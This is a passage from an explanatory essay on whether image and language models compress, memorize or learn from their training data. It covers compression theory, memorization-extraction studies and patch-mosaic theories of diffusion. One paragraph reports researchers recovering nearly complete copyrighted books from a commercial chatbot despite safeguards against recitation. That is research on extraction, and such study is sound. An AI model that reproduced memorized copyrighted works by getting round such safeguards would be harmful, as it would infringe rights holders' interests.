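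Storing repeated data can be worthwhile even when the model has little room. Storing one sequence of flips takes 469 bits, but if it appears 500 times in the training set, storing it saves 469 bits each time. A good compressor of pictures from the Web might therefore learn general rules for most of them and keep near-copies of a few that websites reproduce many times.

By the same reasoning, a model with limited capacity should favor the recurring features of an artist's work, such as her usual colors, over the position of a tree in one picture. We should therefore expect good compression of a body of work to involve learning its style.

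Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, state the idea more generally. They argue that training a language model is lossy compression that keeps only the information useful for its objective. They judge how well a model does this with a formula from information theory, in which the best representation minimizes

I(X; Z) − β × I(Y; Z)

X is the text the model has read so far, Y is the text that follows, and Z is the model's internal representation. I measures how much information two variables share, and β sets the weight given to accurate prediction. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model, its representations first gained information about the text that followed, then lost information about the input that didn't help predict it, and ended up close to the theoretical optimum. Across several families of models, those closer to the optimum tended to do better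 on benchmarks.

These measurements cover what a model keeps of a passage while processing it, not how much of a particular book remains in its weights. They help explain why "compression" covers such different things. An MP3 encoder and a language model both discard what their purpose doesn't require, but an MP3 has to sound like one particular recording, while a language model has to predict text in general.

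### Diffusion models as compressors

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which made diffusion models practical for generating images, calls its models "excellent lossy compressors" and describes how to send a picture with one. The sender and receiver both have the trained model. The sender transmits a very noisy version of the picture, then a series of cleaner ones. The model predicts each cleaner version from the one before, so the sender transmits only the information missing from the prediction. Each step takes about D(q ‖ p) bits, where q is the set of probabilities for the possible cleaner versions when the original picture is known, p is the set the model predicts, and D measures how far apart they are. Broad shapes arrive before fine details, and the receiver can stop at any step and let the model remove the remaining noise.

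"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" measured how compactly a diffusion model could encode color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each of which consists of 3,072 numbers. At 1.78 bits per number, or about 680 bytes per picture, the typical error was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to see. An exact copy needed another 1.97 bits per number, so more than half of the full code described invisible detail, the kind of information that JPEG files leave out.

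Ho and colleagues also described generating a new picture as decompressing random bits. The program runs the same decoder on noise instead of a picture's code, just as we can simulate the coin without the 469 bits. This partly supports the artists' lawyers, since an image generator is a decompressor. But in the compression scheme, the information that picks out a particular photograph is in the 680 bytes from the sender, which random noise replaces when the program generates a picture.

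If the weights held copies of the training pictures, the model should need much shorter codes for them than for new pictures. It needed 3.72 bits per number for the training pictures and 3.75 for new ones. The difference is tiny, but these are averages, so the model could still have stored a few pictures.

Practical diffusion models are not trained purely to compress. Ho and colleagues got the shortest codes when they trained their model to minimize the exact code length. But they chose a simpler formula that gives less weight to fine detail, because it produced the best-looking pictures with only slightly longer codes.

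In *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (2022), Theis, Hoffman and colleagues built a working version of such a compressor, which beat the best generative compression method of the time on small images. According to *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026), Vonderfecht and Liu built similar compressors in 2025 with Stable Diffusion and another image generator, FLUX. So people can use Stable Diffusion to compress a drawing, much as they use JPEG, even if the drawing was made after the model was trained. The model supplies general knowledge of pictures, and the compressed file supplies what is particular to the drawing.

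The artists who sued Stability AI called noisy pictures "compressed copies", and this work also partly supports them. With a suitable code, a noisy picture can take up much less space than the original. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) treats the noisy picture as a lossy version of the original, with a definite size in bits. But the artists were wrong to say that the finished model contains these copies, because training uses them only to adjust the weights.

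### One byte per picture

Discussions of how much the weights could hold usually compare 100,000 gigabytes of images with a two-gigabyte file, figures that Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, often cited. *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the artists' lawsuit, quotes his claim that the file can re-create any of those images. In swyx backup pod's *emad*, a transcript of a podcast interview from late 2022, he gives the same sizes and puts the number of images at two billion, but there he says the file "can create anything". The claim quoted in the order is much stronger, because a file that could re-create any of its training images would be an archive of them.

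The figures are roughly right. They imply an average of 50 kilobytes per image, which is reasonable for pictures on the Web. Mostaque also said that the model has 890 million weights, which take up 1.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. Some accounts give the size as four gigabytes, which is consistent with this because programs often store weights at four bytes each. The number of images is harder to determine. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists a first round of training on the English-captioned part of the LAION collection, which has a little over two billion pictures, and a further round on 170 million larger pictures.

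Mostaque's figures give a compression ratio of 50,000 to 1, whereas Chiang's imaginary server needed only 100 to 1. Mostaque's figures leave about one byte per picture, enough to distinguish only 256 possibilities. Ho's model needed about 680 bytes for a good copy of a thumbnail. Even if the whole file were used for only the 170 million larger pictures, each would get about 12 bytes. The digital rights group EFF made the same argument against the artists' lawsuit, dividing four gigabytes by the five billion images in the whole LAION collection and concluding that the model cannot be storing copies of all of them.

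One byte is probably too generous, because a weight doesn't use all its bits to store training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could encode a string in fewer bits only by storing information about it. As the number of strings grew, the total amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of bits used to write each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The models had at most about 20 million weights, and the result is a lower limit, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) had estimated about 2 bits per weight, using invented facts.

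Nobody has shown that 3.6 bits per weight applies to image generators, but it allows a rough estimate. At that rate, Stable Diffusion's 890 million weights would hold about 3.2 billion bits, or 400 megabytes. That is 1.6 bits per training picture, compared with one bit for the answer to a yes-or-no question.

An average this small means the model cannot store every picture, but it could still store some, because it need not divide its space equally among them. Those 400 megabytes could hold 8,000 pictures at 50 kilobytes each, or 80,000 at 5 kilobytes each. Even 80,000 pictures would be only one in 25,000 of the training set, and storing them would leave no room for anything else. EFF explicitly set aside the question of whether the model stores any of its training images. Only experiments can show which ones it stores.

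Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, which allows the same calculation for text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia to between two and three bits per token, assuming about four characters per token. At that rate, the 8-billion-weight model would have room for less than a thousandth of its training text, which is still around ten billion tokens, or tens of thousands of books.

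Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. With little training text, the models memorized individual passages. Once the text exceeded their capacity, they memorized less in this way and predicted new text better. The researchers suggest that a model without the capacity to store each passage has to share information among them. If image generators behave the same way, Stability AI's billions of pictures were far more than enough to make a model learn mostly general patterns, and the 32 illustrations Kalu used for fine-tuning were far too few, although his training run may have been too short to use the spare capacity.

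### Frozen concentrate and MP3s

A week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied with *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) on his blog, Computational Complexity. He suggested thinking of everything people have written as a random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate. When the program writes, it adds new randomness and produces some version of the original. There are many good ways to write a Wikipedia article on a given topic, and ChatGPT only has to produce one of them. Fortnow thought that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, similarly produced random examples of what art might have been.

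He expressed this with an idea from the theory of computation, the Kolmogorov structure function. For a given text x, we look for the shortest program p that describes a set of m texts including x, such that

length of p + log₂ m ≈ K(x)

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. We can also describe x with another two-part code, in which p describes the kind of thing x is and log₂ m bits identify it among the m things of that kind. For the coin, p would describe the set of all sequences with 900 heads in 1,000 flips, and about 464 bits would pick out the one that occurred. Giving the exact number of heads takes about ten bits, so the total is the same as before.

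Fortnow was describing an ideal. As he pointed out, no procedure can always find the shortest p, so real programs will make mistakes. A real model may also keep some of the randomness. The set it has learned could contain only one picture, in which case a random choice from it would be a copy of that picture.

A reader objected under Fortnow's post that Chiang was never talking about exact wording, and argued that ChatGPT reconstructs the knowledge and grammar in its training text. The objection is fair about facts. A Wikipedia article can be written well in many ways, but the area of a room has only one correct value, and a random choice among plausible areas will usually be wrong. In such cases, Fortnow's account predicts the same false answers as Chiang's. Pictures are mostly more like the article, since there is no single correct way to draw a princess in a forest.

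Sag calls the word "compression" accurate but misleading. He argues that nearly everyone treats an MP3 as equivalent to the original recording, so people will assume that a compressed training set is equivalent to the original works. He thinks the word lets people avoid the difficult empirical question of how much a model has memorized. He is right, but calling the process "learning" doesn't answer that question either.

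Sag's criticism applies better to people who borrowed Chiang's comparison than to Chiang, who compared the models to a blurry picture and a photocopier that changed the numbers. Chiang even claimed that a user would never get an exact match from a language model "because the words aren't what's being stored". Researchers have since extracted long passages of books word for word, so that claim was too favorable to AI companies.

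Chiang's description of what is lost holds up better. Training on billions of works must discard most of what is particular to each one, and the model fills the gaps with what is typical. Chiang also predicted that OpenAI would avoid training its next model on chatbot text, because this would degrade the model as repeated saving degrades a JPEG. He said that his analogy would no longer apply once models produced output as good as their input. Developers now often train models on selected text from other models, so by his own test the analogy has weakened. But the coin example suggests that he was right about the danger, even for a model that never stores a flip. If we estimated the bias afresh from 1,000 simulated flips, it would typically shift by about one percentage point, and after many rounds it could end up far from 90 percent unless someone checked it against the real coin.

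The loss of information matters for style too. A model with limited capacity is unlikely to keep a choice that an illustrator made for one character in one picture. It could therefore learn everything that Mengert's pictures have in common and still not reproduce the decisions that she found missing from the output of Kalu's model.

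## How much of the training material can be recovered from a model?

An image generator can store some of its training pictures in its weights but nowhere near all of them, and we can't tell from its size which ones it keeps. Researchers have tried to find out by getting models to reproduce their training material. The amount they recover varies enormously from one work to the next, and the evidence is more detailed for books than for pictures.

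### Memorization and extraction

Memorization refers to what a model's weights contain. Extraction, in Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* reprints, means that a user deliberately makes a model output a near-exact copy of a training work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, regret that the technical term is "memorization" because it makes people think of a student preparing for an exam.

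A model may store a work in its weights even when attempts to extract it fail. The prompt may be poor, a filter may block the output, or the model may store the work too weakly to reproduce it in any practical number of tries.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this last possibility with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights Meta has published. Anyone with the weights can calculate, without generating any text, how likely the model is to continue a passage exactly. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of *The Da Vinci Code* at a time and calculated the probability of the next 50. To account for ordinary predictability, they did the same with a book by the same author that was published too late for Meta to have trained on it. They excluded the newer book's quotations from older texts and used the highest probability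 among its remaining passages as the threshold for ordinary predictability.

By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The least likely passages that still counted as memorized had a probability of about 10⁻²¹ of appearing in any one try. At a thousand tries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of producing one.

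Tests that count only exact matches also miss near-verbatim copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86 percent chance of reproducing with at most five tokens changed.

A model can also match a passage without having memorized it. Cooper and Swanberg's team tested another open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of passages from its training set and about 1.8 percent of passages from articles written after its training data ended. Roughly a quarter of the apparent copying could therefore have been prediction rather than memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, so a long match is much better evidence of memorization than a short one.

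### Copies from Stable Diffusion

Most of the figures people still quote about copying by image models come from two early studies of Stable Diffusion. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) generated a picture from each of 9,000 random training captions, then used a copy-detection program to find its closest match among 12 million training pictures. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88 percent, scored above 0.5 for similarity, and the researchers saw a lot of copying among these. They counted a picture as a copy even if only one object or the background reappeared. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20 percent of the time.

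The researchers thought 1.88 percent was too low, because they had searched less than 0.6 percent of the training data. But their prompts were real training captions, which may lead the model to reproduce stored pictures more often than prompts users write. Even so, none of the generated pictures matched the training picture whose caption was its prompt.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked only for near-identical copies of whole pictures. They took the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they suspected memorization when at least ten of the 500 were almost the same. They compared these pictures with the originals and confirmed 107 near-copies. Most of the originals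 appeared in the training set at least 100 times. More than half were photographs of people, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters, so only a small share were art.

Lawyers for AI companies have described this result as about a hundred copies in 175 million images, or one in 1.6 million. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, objects that the 500 images generated per caption were repeated attempts at the same target, so the denominator should be 350,000. That makes the figure about one in 3,300. He warns against using even this as a rate of copying, since his team was looking for leaks of private information and wanted a count that nobody could dispute. Lawyers made a similar mistake with his team's 2020 study of the language model GPT-2, citing its 600 memorized passages as 600 out of billions, although the researchers had checked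 only 1,800 candidates by hand.

As an estimate for the whole training set, the one-in-3,300 figure could be too low, because the definition of a copy was strict, or too high, because Carlini's team chose the pictures most likely to be memorized. It also measures something different from the 1.88 percent figure. Carlini's team counted how many of the chosen training pictures it could recover, while Somepalli's team counted how many outputs contained something from a training picture.

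Carlini's team also showed how much extraction can miss. They trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, and recovered 1,280 of them, about 2.5 percent. But a statistical test identified about 70 percent of the photographs used in training, while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of those that were not. The models had not necessarily memorized 70 percent of the collection, because training can leave a trace that is detectable but far too faint to rebuild the picture.

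### Newer image generators

Stability AI removed many duplicates from the training set for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, and the model produced exact copies of training pictures much less often. Research on memorization still relies on a list of 500 captions that Ryan Webster published in 2023, all of which make version 1.4 reproduce a training picture. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested version 2.0 only for template memorization, in which the model repeats a picture's layout but varies some details. For many of the captions on Webster's list, version 2.0 no longer reproduced the picture even in that form.

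*MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for image generators, seems to contradict this, since Stable Diffusion 2 had the highest memorization of all the models tested. The difference probably comes from the scoring. *MMDT* measured whether an output matched a training picture in content as well as in pixels, and found much stronger memorization of content. A model could therefore score highly by drawing the right subject in roughly the right way. Some famous pictures seem to be recoverable from most models, though. Every generator in the comparison except DALL-E 2 could reproduce the painting of the Declaration of Independence.

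*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) checked ordinary outputs for copying by comparing 2,500 generated artworks from each of two models with 2,500 works by people. It flagged any output that was closer to a human work than 99 percent of independent human works in the same style are to one another. Every flagged picture showed an entirely different subject from its match. This is only mild evidence against routine copying, because 2,500 works are a tiny sample of what such models train on, and a copy of anything outside the sample would have gone unnoticed.

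There are few reliable figures for later systems. Verified lists of memorized pictures are scarce for SDXL, the larger model that Stability AI released in 2023. To test a remedy on SDXL, *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) therefore had to induce memorization by fine-tuning the model on 51 pictures from Webster's list. The 107 near-copies came from a 2022 model, and nobody knows what the same search would find in the best generators of 2026.

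### Books in language models

For text, researchers have measured memorization of individual works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public. At every tenth character of each book, they calculated the probability that a model given 50 tokens would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. To reach that threshold, the model has to give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87 percent on average, since 0.87⁵⁰ is roughly 0.001. As a check, they ran the same calculation on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

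Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words, it wrote out nearly the whole book. Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the other books. The table compares three models whose developers all used Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both titles. The table uses a stricter threshold of 1 percent, so its figure for *Harry Potter* is a little lower.

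| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

*Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, were both in the training set but were not memorized to the same extent. Models trained on *Harry Potter* also memorized different amounts of it. The amount varied even among models of similar size from different companies. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model had memorized 4 percent and Alibaba's 72-billion-weight model 6 percent.

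These percentages depend on how much of the book the researchers supply in the prompt. They found about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. But large parts of other books stayed below the threshold at every prompt length they tried.

Companies usually add safeguards to their commercial chatbots to stop them from reciting books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues nevertheless recovered almost the full text of two in-copyright books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their experiments covered eleven in-copyright books and models from four companies, and most recovered 10 percent or less of the book's text.

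### Why models memorize some works

The best-established cause of memorization is duplication in the training data. In Somepalli's study, the training pictures that Stable Diffusion matched most closely appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a typical picture. Duplication matters only if some pictures are repeated more than others. The same researchers note that a training set in which every picture appears 1,000 times should produce the same model as one in which every picture appears once, given the same amount of training. Removing duplicates helps only partly. When Carlini's team removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained the model, the number of recovered photographs fell from 1,280 to 986.

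Models trained on small sets copy training images even when the set contains no duplicates. Somepalli's team trained diffusion models on photographs of celebrities' faces. Models trained on 300 or 3,000 faces copied some of them outright, while the outputs of a model trained on the full 30,000 were, on average, no closer to the training faces than those faces were to one another. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) reports that a model trained on a small enough set could restore a training image almost perfectly when 95 percent of it was hidden.

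*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) offers an explanation of which items a model copies. It starts from an ideal diffusion model with unlimited capacity and perfect training, which would learn a probability distribution with one peak centered on each training picture. Where many peaks overlap, the model can generate pictures that lie between the examples, but where a peak stands alone, anything it generates there will be close to a copy of that one picture.

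Whether a hill stands alone depends on how many other training pictures are likely to be nearby:

expected neighbors of x = P × p(x)

Here P is the number of training pictures, and p(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn picture of the same general kind falls within a fixed distance of x. Suppose P is 50,000. If p(x) is one in 1,000, we expect about 50 training pictures that close to x, and the model can generalize. If p(x) is one in a million, we expect 0.05, so x is probably alone and the model will copy it. Merger and Goldt prove that the change between these behaviors is abrupt for pictures with a very large number of dimensions. Since p(x) varies from place to place, the same model can copy in some places and generalize in others.

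Researchers trained models on parts of CIFAR-10 and on celebrity portraits. They counted an output as a copy if the nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The models copied isolated pictures more often than those with close neighbors, and as the training set grew, copying disappeared first where pictures were crowded together. Airplanes and ships, which often share a plain blue background, were copied less often than cars and trucks. Portraits with hats vary more than portraits without hats, and the models copied the ones with hats more often.

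The change was gradual in these experiments, not abrupt as in the theory, perhaps because real pictures have a limited number of dimensions. The pictures were also tiny, and the theory measures distance between pixels. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, where different pictures may count as close. Still, the theory helps explain the effects of duplicates and specific prompts. A hundred copies of one photograph make its hill taller without adding any different pictures nearby. Merger and Goldt suggest that a specific prompt has a similar effect to a small training set, because it narrows down the pictures that matter. A prompt with a person's full name may narrow them down to a single picture.

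Their account also explains why a model can reproduce a rare picture that appears only once in its training set. Carlini's team tried to extract the 500 most unusual training pictures from Imagen, a Google image generator with 2 billion weights. Imagen reproduced three, none of which had a duplicate. The same search on Stable Diffusion recovered none of 10,000. The researchers attributed the difference partly to Imagen's greater size and longer training.

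Larger models generally memorize more. When Carlini's team varied the size of their CIFAR-10 models from 25 million to 130 million weights, the share of training pictures they could identify as such at a fixed rate of false alarms rose from 17 to 43 percent, though not perfectly steadily. Among language models, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had memorized much less than the 70B version.

The length of training also affects how much a model copies. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) distinguishes the point at which a model starts to make good new pictures from a later point at which it starts to copy. The gap between them widens as the training set grows, so a developer with plenty of data can stop training long before copying begins. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern in diffusion models that generate text, where copying starts later in proportion to the size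 of the training set. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) reports that the quality of a model of three-dimensional objects stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps, while memorization continued to rise.

Nobody has published a search of Kalu's model for near-copies of Hollie Mengert's illustrations, so we do not know whether his short training run was long enough for the model to start copying them.

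### Does copying rule out learning?

In The Atlantic, Alex Reisner infers from this research that the learning metaphor is wrong. He describes a language model as essentially "a huge database of contexts" and the tokens most likely to follow them. He also reports that an independent researcher showed him how to get near-exact copies of several dozen training images from Stable Diffusion, including a promotional photograph for the TV show *Garfunkel and Oates*.

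Reisner is right about the companies' denials. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of what they learn from, and a single recovered book would refute that general claim. If a model can write out *Harry Potter*, its weights contain the text in some form, however the law classifies it.

A model that stores training material may also generalize. A database of stored contexts should fail when the context is new, but OLMo 2 predicted the next ten tokens exactly in some Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. Many of these were probably stock phrases, though completing a stock phrase in a new article is already a small generalization. Merger and Goldt's experiments are more direct evidence, since the same model copied in one region and produced new pictures in another.

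The main reply to Reisner is that memorization is uneven. By the 2025 measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. That is a lower limit, but memorization was still uneven under a more sensitive test. Of the four books that Cooper and Swanberg's team examined in 2026, the model had memorized between 31 and 69 percent of each of three, and effectively none of the fourth, *Killer Instinct*. So we can infer very little about one book from finding another in a model. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues criticized both sides in the lawsuits for ignoring this unevenness, the plaintiffs for calling models giant copy machines and the companies for saying that models contain only statistical correlations.

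In a passage quoted by Authors Alliance, Matthew Sag argues that memorization is hard to prevent because most ways of reducing it would also weaken a model's ability to learn useful and unobjectionable things. Carlini's team found that the diffusion models that made better pictures also leaked more information about their training data, which is consistent with Sag's argument. If Sag is right, copying and learning come from the same process, and evidence of one is not evidence against the other. OpenAI, which says it is working to eliminate memorization, would then find it hard to do so without weakening its models' ability to learn.

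A good reply to the argument from unevenness is that the works models memorize are often famous ones, because famous works appear on the Web many times. An average over all of Books3 gives an obscure manual the same weight as *Harry Potter*, which has far more readers and far more money at stake. The owner of a famous work that a model has memorized gets little comfort from learning that it memorized little else, so the companies' low averages are a poor defense. But this reply does not support Reisner's general claim, because duplication makes famous works exceptions.

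The most contested cases involving pictures are harder to classify. Disney's complaint against the image generator Midjourney includes recognizable pictures of Elsa, Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Yet a model could learn Elsa's appearance from thousands of pictures and draw her in a new pose without having stored any one of them. Carlini's team faced the same question when Stable Diffusion produced a recognizable photograph of Barack Obama. They did not count it as memorized because it was not close to any one training picture. By their definition, even a perfect likeness of a character would not count as an extracted image unless it closely matched a particular training picture.

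Few pictures by a less famous illustrator are likely to appear a hundred times in a training set, so duplication probably won't cause a model to store them, although the model might store a very unusual picture that isn't duplicated. The model is more likely to imitate her style, which a search for near-copies would not detect.

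## How do models make images that are not copies?

Image generators rarely produce near-copies of pictures in their training sets, but a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could produce only such copies. "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize," the physicist Giulio Biroli said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*. New pictures must therefore come from some way real models fall short of the objective. A model could fall short by mixing stored pieces, as the compressor description implies, or by learning regularities that hold for pictures in general, as the learner description implies.

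### Why a perfect model could only copy

To make a training example, the developer mixes a picture with random noise:

x = √a × y + √(1 − a) × noise

Here y is the original picture, x is the noisy one, and a falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. The network has to work out the noise from x alone. The best possible prediction depends on which training picture x came from, and at high noise levels x could have come from many of them. The ideal calculation therefore includes all of them. Researchers call its result the ideal score, which is the direction in which a noisy picture should move:

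s(x) = Σ w(y) × (√a × y − x) ÷ (1 − a)

The sum runs over the training set. Each term is a pull from the noisy picture toward one training picture, and w(y) is the probability that x came from that picture:

w(y) = exp(−‖x − √a × y‖² ÷ 2(1 − a)) ÷ Z

‖x − √a × y‖² is the squared distance between the two pictures, the sum of the squared differences at every pixel. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the training pictures, so the weights add up to one. Nearby training pictures get large weights, and distant ones get weights near zero.

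To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, where the weights are nearly equal, and moves step by step in the direction of s(x). If a step brings x closer to one training picture, that picture's weight rises, and the next step pulls x closer still. As the noise falls, 2(1 − a) shrinks, so small differences in distance affect the weights more. One weight soon approaches 1, and the program outputs the training picture with that weight.

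A tiny example shows how this works. Suppose that pictures have four pixels, with black recorded as −1 and white as +1, and that the training set contains one all-black and one all-white picture. In this case the weights depend only on the sum of the four pixel values:

w(white) ÷ w(black) = exp(2√a × sum ÷ (1 − a))

Suppose the noisy picture is (0.9, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2) when a is 0.5. Its pixels sum to 1.2, so the all-white picture is about 30 times as likely as the all-black one and gets 97 percent of the weight. The third pixel is closer to black, but the program pulls it toward white with the others. From almost any starting noise, the program ends at one of the two training pictures.

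### Locality and the patch mosaic

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Stanford researchers Kamb and Ganguli (2025) looked for simple restrictions that would keep a network from computing the ideal score. According to Quanta Magazine, Kamb got the idea from the extra fingers in early AI pictures, which reminded him of how embryos develop, with cells responding to their neighbors without a plan of the whole body.

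Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. These networks are local, meaning the output at each pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels. They are also translation equivariant: shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere.

With locality, the best possible calculation has the same form as before, but each pixel has its own weights, which compare only the window around that pixel with the corresponding windows in the training pictures. If the window in the four-pixel example is a single pixel, the program no longer uses the sum. For the third pixel, the ratio of white to black is exp(2√a × (−0.3) ÷ (1 − a)), or about 0.43, so black gets 70 percent of the weight. The third pixel turns black and the other three turn white. Since each pixel can turn black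 or white, the program can make 2⁴ = 16 pictures, of which 14 are new.

A window of one pixel is too small to preserve any structure. Kamb and Ganguli work through the same training set with larger pictures and windows of three by three pixels. Every pixel in a finished picture must then match the majority color of its window. White stripes two pixels wide can appear on a black background, but a lone white pixel can't, because eight of the nine pixels in its window are black. The number of possible pictures still grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

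Locality and equivariance have different effects, which Kamb and Ganguli worked out separately:

| Restriction on the network | What it can generate |
|---|---|
| None | The training pictures |
| Equivariance only | Training pictures shifted to a new position |
| Locality only | Mixtures of patches from different training pictures, each in its original position |
| Both | Mixtures of patches from different training pictures, placed anywhere |

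They call the last kind of picture a patch mosaic. They proved that if the process settles down at the end, every pixel has exactly the value of the central pixel of some training patch, and that patch is closer to the window around the pixel than any other training patch. Neighboring windows overlap, so nearby patches have to be consistent with one another, but distant parts of the picture do not.

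Kamb and Ganguli then tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on four standard collections of tiny pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrity faces. They gave each network and their formula the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. For the best-predicted network on each collection, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula needs no training because it computes a picture directly from the training set. Kamb and Ganguli took only the size of its window from the trained networks, where the window starts large and shrinks as the picture takes shape.

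Networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula often predicted the same mistakes from the same noise. In the late stages the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, by Niedoba and colleagues, presents an independently developed method that also imitates trained networks by combining local patches. Its results consistently look similar to those of the networks.

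### Networks with attention

Most image generators also use self-attention, which lets each part of a picture draw on every other part, so the assumption of locality no longer holds. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a published network of this kind, trained on the everyday objects of CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77. The ideal score, which can only return training pictures, got 0.48 on the same test, so a formula can reach a moderate r² without producing anything new.

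In some cases the network with attention produced an incoherent picture much like the mosaic, and in others a coherent picture that had little in common with it. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to form a recognizable object from the mosaic, sharpening the foreground and smoothing the background. Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) partly explain this in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*. They extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end and concluded that attention makes local features fit together across the whole picture. They confirmed this on a dataset designed for the purpose.

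A year later Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, found that the local formula works much better for attention-based networks early in training. The median r² was roughly 0.85 to 0.93 after about 10 to 30 passes through the training set, then slowly declined. So these networks seem to begin with something like a patch mosaic and depart from it later. The theory does not explain what they learn after that.

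Hunt and colleagues also worked out that a local model copies when the window around a pixel holds more than log₂ N bits of information about the original picture, the amount needed to identify one picture among N. Otherwise it generalizes. The limit is about 15.6 bits for 50,000 pictures, and would be about 31 for the 2.3 billion in Stable Diffusion's first round of training. At a given noise level, the width of the largest window that avoids copying grows only with the square root of log N, so 46,000 times as many pictures would allow a window about 1.4 times as wide. Noise hides information, so the window can be large at the start but must shrink as the picture becomes clearer.

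### Where locality comes from

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the locality behind a model's novel pictures comes from the training images, not only from the design of the network. In most images, nearby pixels are much more closely related than distant ones, so a network that learns to remove noise well will rely mostly on nearby pixels.

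Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither the data nor locality is enough to explain how models make new images. They trained several versions of the same convolutional network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces. Pooling layers shrink the picture between filters, which widens the window. The standard version, with three pooling layers, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four, the network mostly copied its training pictures, and with two it drew badly distorted faces. Computing fewer features at each position left the window unchanged but made the faces blurry.

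The data were the same every time, so the design of the network must matter. The blurry faces show that window size isn't the only part of the design that matters. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when its network's limitations happen to suit the kind of picture it is learning. But a thousand faces is a very small training set, and with more pictures the version with four pooling layers might have stopped copying.

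### Separate training sets, nearly the same pictures

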